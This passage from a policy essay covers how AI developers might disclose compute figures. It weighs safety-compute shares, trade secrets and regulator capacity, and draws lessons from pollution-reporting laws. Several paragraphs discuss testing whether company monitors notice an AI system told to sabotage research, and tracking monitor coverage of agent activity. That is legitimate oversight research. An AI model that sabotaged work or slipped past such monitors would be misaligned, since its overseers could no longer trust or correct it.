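These figures could nevertheless help test a commitment Anthropic has already made. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but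 did not work on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of a doubling in speed has a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to settle the first condition, but compute figures could help with the second. Suppose research compute used to triple every year. If it still does, faster compute growth cannot explain the speedup. If it now triples twice a year, growing ninefold, compute might explain all of it. An official could tell these cases apart even if each year's figure were off by 20 percent.

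### Where safety shares and spending totals fail

A safety share measures how much a company puts into safety research, not whether the research succeeds. Two companies could each use 6 percent of their research compute on safety, and one might learn to detect deception in its models while the other learned nothing. A company could also invent a safety test that needs half the compute, and its share would fall even though its models were no less safe.

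Campaigners' definitions for compute caps make the share even less informative. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let harmful work escape the cap, and they treat any activity that uses little compute as negligible. Both choices make sense for a cap, but much good safety research uses little compute. Dean and Larsen add that companies can drift into reporting whatever makes the figure look better without anyone lying.

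The share of compute spent on safety is still the right figure for checking a pledge expressed in compute, such as OpenAI's 2023 promise of a fifth of its secured compute. For most other decisions, an agency would learn more from one of the tests that Chan and colleagues propose, in which the company tells an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and measures how often the company's monitors notice.

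The amount of compute spent on monitoring is more useful than a general safety share because officials can compare it with the activity being monitored. If a company's agents use three times as much compute as last quarter but its monitors use no more than they did then, the monitors may have become more efficient, or the company may be checking a smaller share of the agents' work. An inspector could find out which explanation is right.

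Total spending is the least useful guide for inspectors. Suppose a company spends $4.5 billion on research compute and $1 billion on research staff and data, so compute makes up 82 percent of the total. If chip rents rise from $2 to $2.74 an hour, that share reaches 86 percent and total research spending rises by 30 percent, even though the company is doing the same work. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking compute's share of research spending as a sign of automation, but they acknowledge that prices and large training runs can also change that share.

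Investors have better reasons than safety inspectors to want more detail about spending. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) wrote before the share sale that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company did not disclose how much it earned through each one or paid them. Strauss and O'Reilly argue that such gaps increase financial risk and lead investors to put money in the wrong places. A safety inspector could use the contracts to trace chips, but the amounts in them would rarely change which sites the inspector visits.

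Orders for new computing capacity are more useful to a regulator than past spending because they give advance notice, and an agency may need a year to hire and train an inspector. But orders can't show what the company will do with the chips.

### Trade secrets and access

Companies have good reasons to keep some of these figures private. Chan and colleagues note that many leading developers stopped publishing their pre-training compute in 2024. They rate the division of compute as highly sensitive because it shows rivals how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. A foreign government could use the same information to judge how far behind it is, and the locations of large clusters might help it plan sabotage.

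The danger of disclosure depends greatly on how much detail is disclosed. A training total might show a rival that a more efficient method exists, but not how it works. The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would include code and datasets, and a thief who copied them could reproduce the method. An agency that collected every company's logs would become an obvious target for spies. Auditors could instead read the logs at the company and take away only their conclusions.

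Suppose a company used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for last year's model and 9.6 × 10^25 for this year's. The table compares four ways to release those totals. The ranges are 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP and 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

| Method | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Compute grew fourfold | Rivals learn this at once |
| Published ranges | Growth was somewhere between nothing and tenfold | Too vague to separate compute from better methods |
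| Publication after a year | Compute grew fourfold, a year late | Too late for the public to influence the model's release |
| Confidential filing | Nothing | The public has to trust the agency |

Publishing training totals as ranges is a poor compromise, because researchers mainly want growth rates, which ranges obscure. Publishing exact totals after a delay would preserve the growth rates, and the agency could have the figures immediately. But the commercial harm from publishing the training total alone seems too small to justify even a delay, a view close to Ritchie's. Delay makes more sense for a detailed breakdown of experiments.

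Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only totals for the industry. There are so few frontier developers that a total might not hide much about each one. Suppose the industry used 1,000 units of compute. A company that used 300, and knew that three small rivals used 100 between them, could work out that its main competitor used 600.

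Confidential filing is already under way in Europe. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive.

An independent reviewer can make confidential evidence somewhat easier to trust. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the company shared both the full draft and the version it planned to publish. METR could judge whether the cuts were reasonable and whether they misled readers, while rivals saw only the shorter version.

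### What other disclosure laws achieved

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who study public policy, wrote a 2006 paper with Elena Fagotto on when compulsory disclosure changes behaviour. They compared eight American systems, including financial reports and nutrition labels, and concluded that disclosure works only when both the people who use the information and the organisations that report it make it part of their everyday decisions.

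Hygiene grades for Los Angeles restaurants, which seemed to be an ideal example of disclosure, may not have reduced food poisoning. From 1998, the county made restaurants display a grade where customers could see it before choosing a meal. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent. Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the case in 2019 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across Southern California before the grades were introduced. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same fall.

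Few people will choose a chatbot by its training compute, so disclosure would put little customer pressure on AI companies. The figures would more likely be used by officials and researchers, and would have to fit into their work, for example by arriving before a scheduled threshold review.

The best-known comparison is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories to publish their releases of toxic chemicals every year. The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?* traces the inventory to the right-to-know movement and public alarm after the Bhopal disaster in India. In 1988, as the first reports appeared, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent. Reported releases of the chemicals originally listed fell by almost half over the next decade.

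Some of that fall did not reflect lower releases. A factory reports a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount, so a small reduction in use can take its reported releases to zero. Lori Snyder estimated that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton found in 2006 that air monitors did not show reductions as large as factories had reported.

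It is also unclear how much of the real reduction disclosure caused. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* points out that earlier evidence came mainly from share prices, which fell for heavy polluters, but a fall in share price does not show that a factory changed anything. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel looked at factories directly and found that large ones and those near their company's headquarters improved most. Factories owned by listed companies did worse than privately owned ones, which weakens the case for relying on shareholders to do the regulator's work.

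Greenhouse gas reporting shows the risk of thresholds more directly. American power plants must report their emissions if they exceed 25,000 tons a year. The Niskanen Center describes a study of companies that owned plants on both sides of that line. These companies cut emission rates at the plants that had to report and raised them at the plants that did not. An AI developer that reported only its largest models could similarly shift its effort to models just below the threshold. Reporting a company-wide total would make this harder to hide.

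### Whether regulators could use the reports

The European unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Eight think tanks asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders, which expects officials to act mostly on complaints until the team grows (2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*). In October, the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

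The European unit's 36 people could still handle a good deal of compute reporting. If five developers each filed a report every two weeks with 30 project descriptions, as Dean and Larsen suggest, officials would receive 3,900 descriptions a year. At an hour each, reading them would take two to three people. If one description in ten needed another 20 hours of questions, the agency would need about five more. Together, these staff would make up a fifth of the unit, which is a lot for one kind of evidence but not impossible.

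A regulator would find it harder to hire people who understand the descriptions, because the same companies want to hire them. Raw data also needs interpreting before outsiders can use it. In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp describe the toxics inventory as so large and complex that some American states began producing their own reports and analysis. An AI agency with few experts should probably begin with the short, frequent figures, such as internal inference and notices of planned runs, and ask for details only when something looks odd.

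### Cotra's case for open evidence

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to treat checking companies' claims as the main task, as many of these proposals do. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, and scientists have no settled way to measure the danger. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and to publish as much of it as they can.

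Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn about one another's safety methods, which are hard to share privately because of legal and social barriers. Outside scientists, who stand to gain much less than company employees from faster AI development, could help set standards. And the public could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, so a company would gain less from hiring a friendly one.

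Some secrecy would remain. Cotra notes that METR's report on the Hugging Face hack explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code. METR's later assessment of Anthropic had to leave out far more. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. Outside scientists would be most useful in such a case, but they could not see the evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the evidence might speed up other developers. This is also a safety argument, so openness carries a real risk.

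The AI Futures Project would accept that drawback as part of an international agreement. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the project's plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly and make nearly everything that one AI researcher can see open to everyone else. Few governments or companies would agree to this today, and it would be reckless without an agreement limiting what each side does with the knowledge.

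Cotra's objection to premature auditing is weaker for compute figures than for broad claims about safety. An auditor can already check a claim as precise as "this run used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP", but not one as vague as "our monitoring is adequate". The argument for publication still applies to the methods behind the figure. If an auditor decides that a project served only safety, other researchers should be able to see the rule behind that decision and some examples, even if the project's code stays secret.

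*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* suggests risk reports as a suitable place for such evidence. A risk report collects the evidence about danger and describes the biggest problems with the company's precautions, whereas a safety case argues that a system is safe. A risk report could state that internal inference had tripled, how much of that activity the monitors covered, and how often they had missed a planted act of sabotage.
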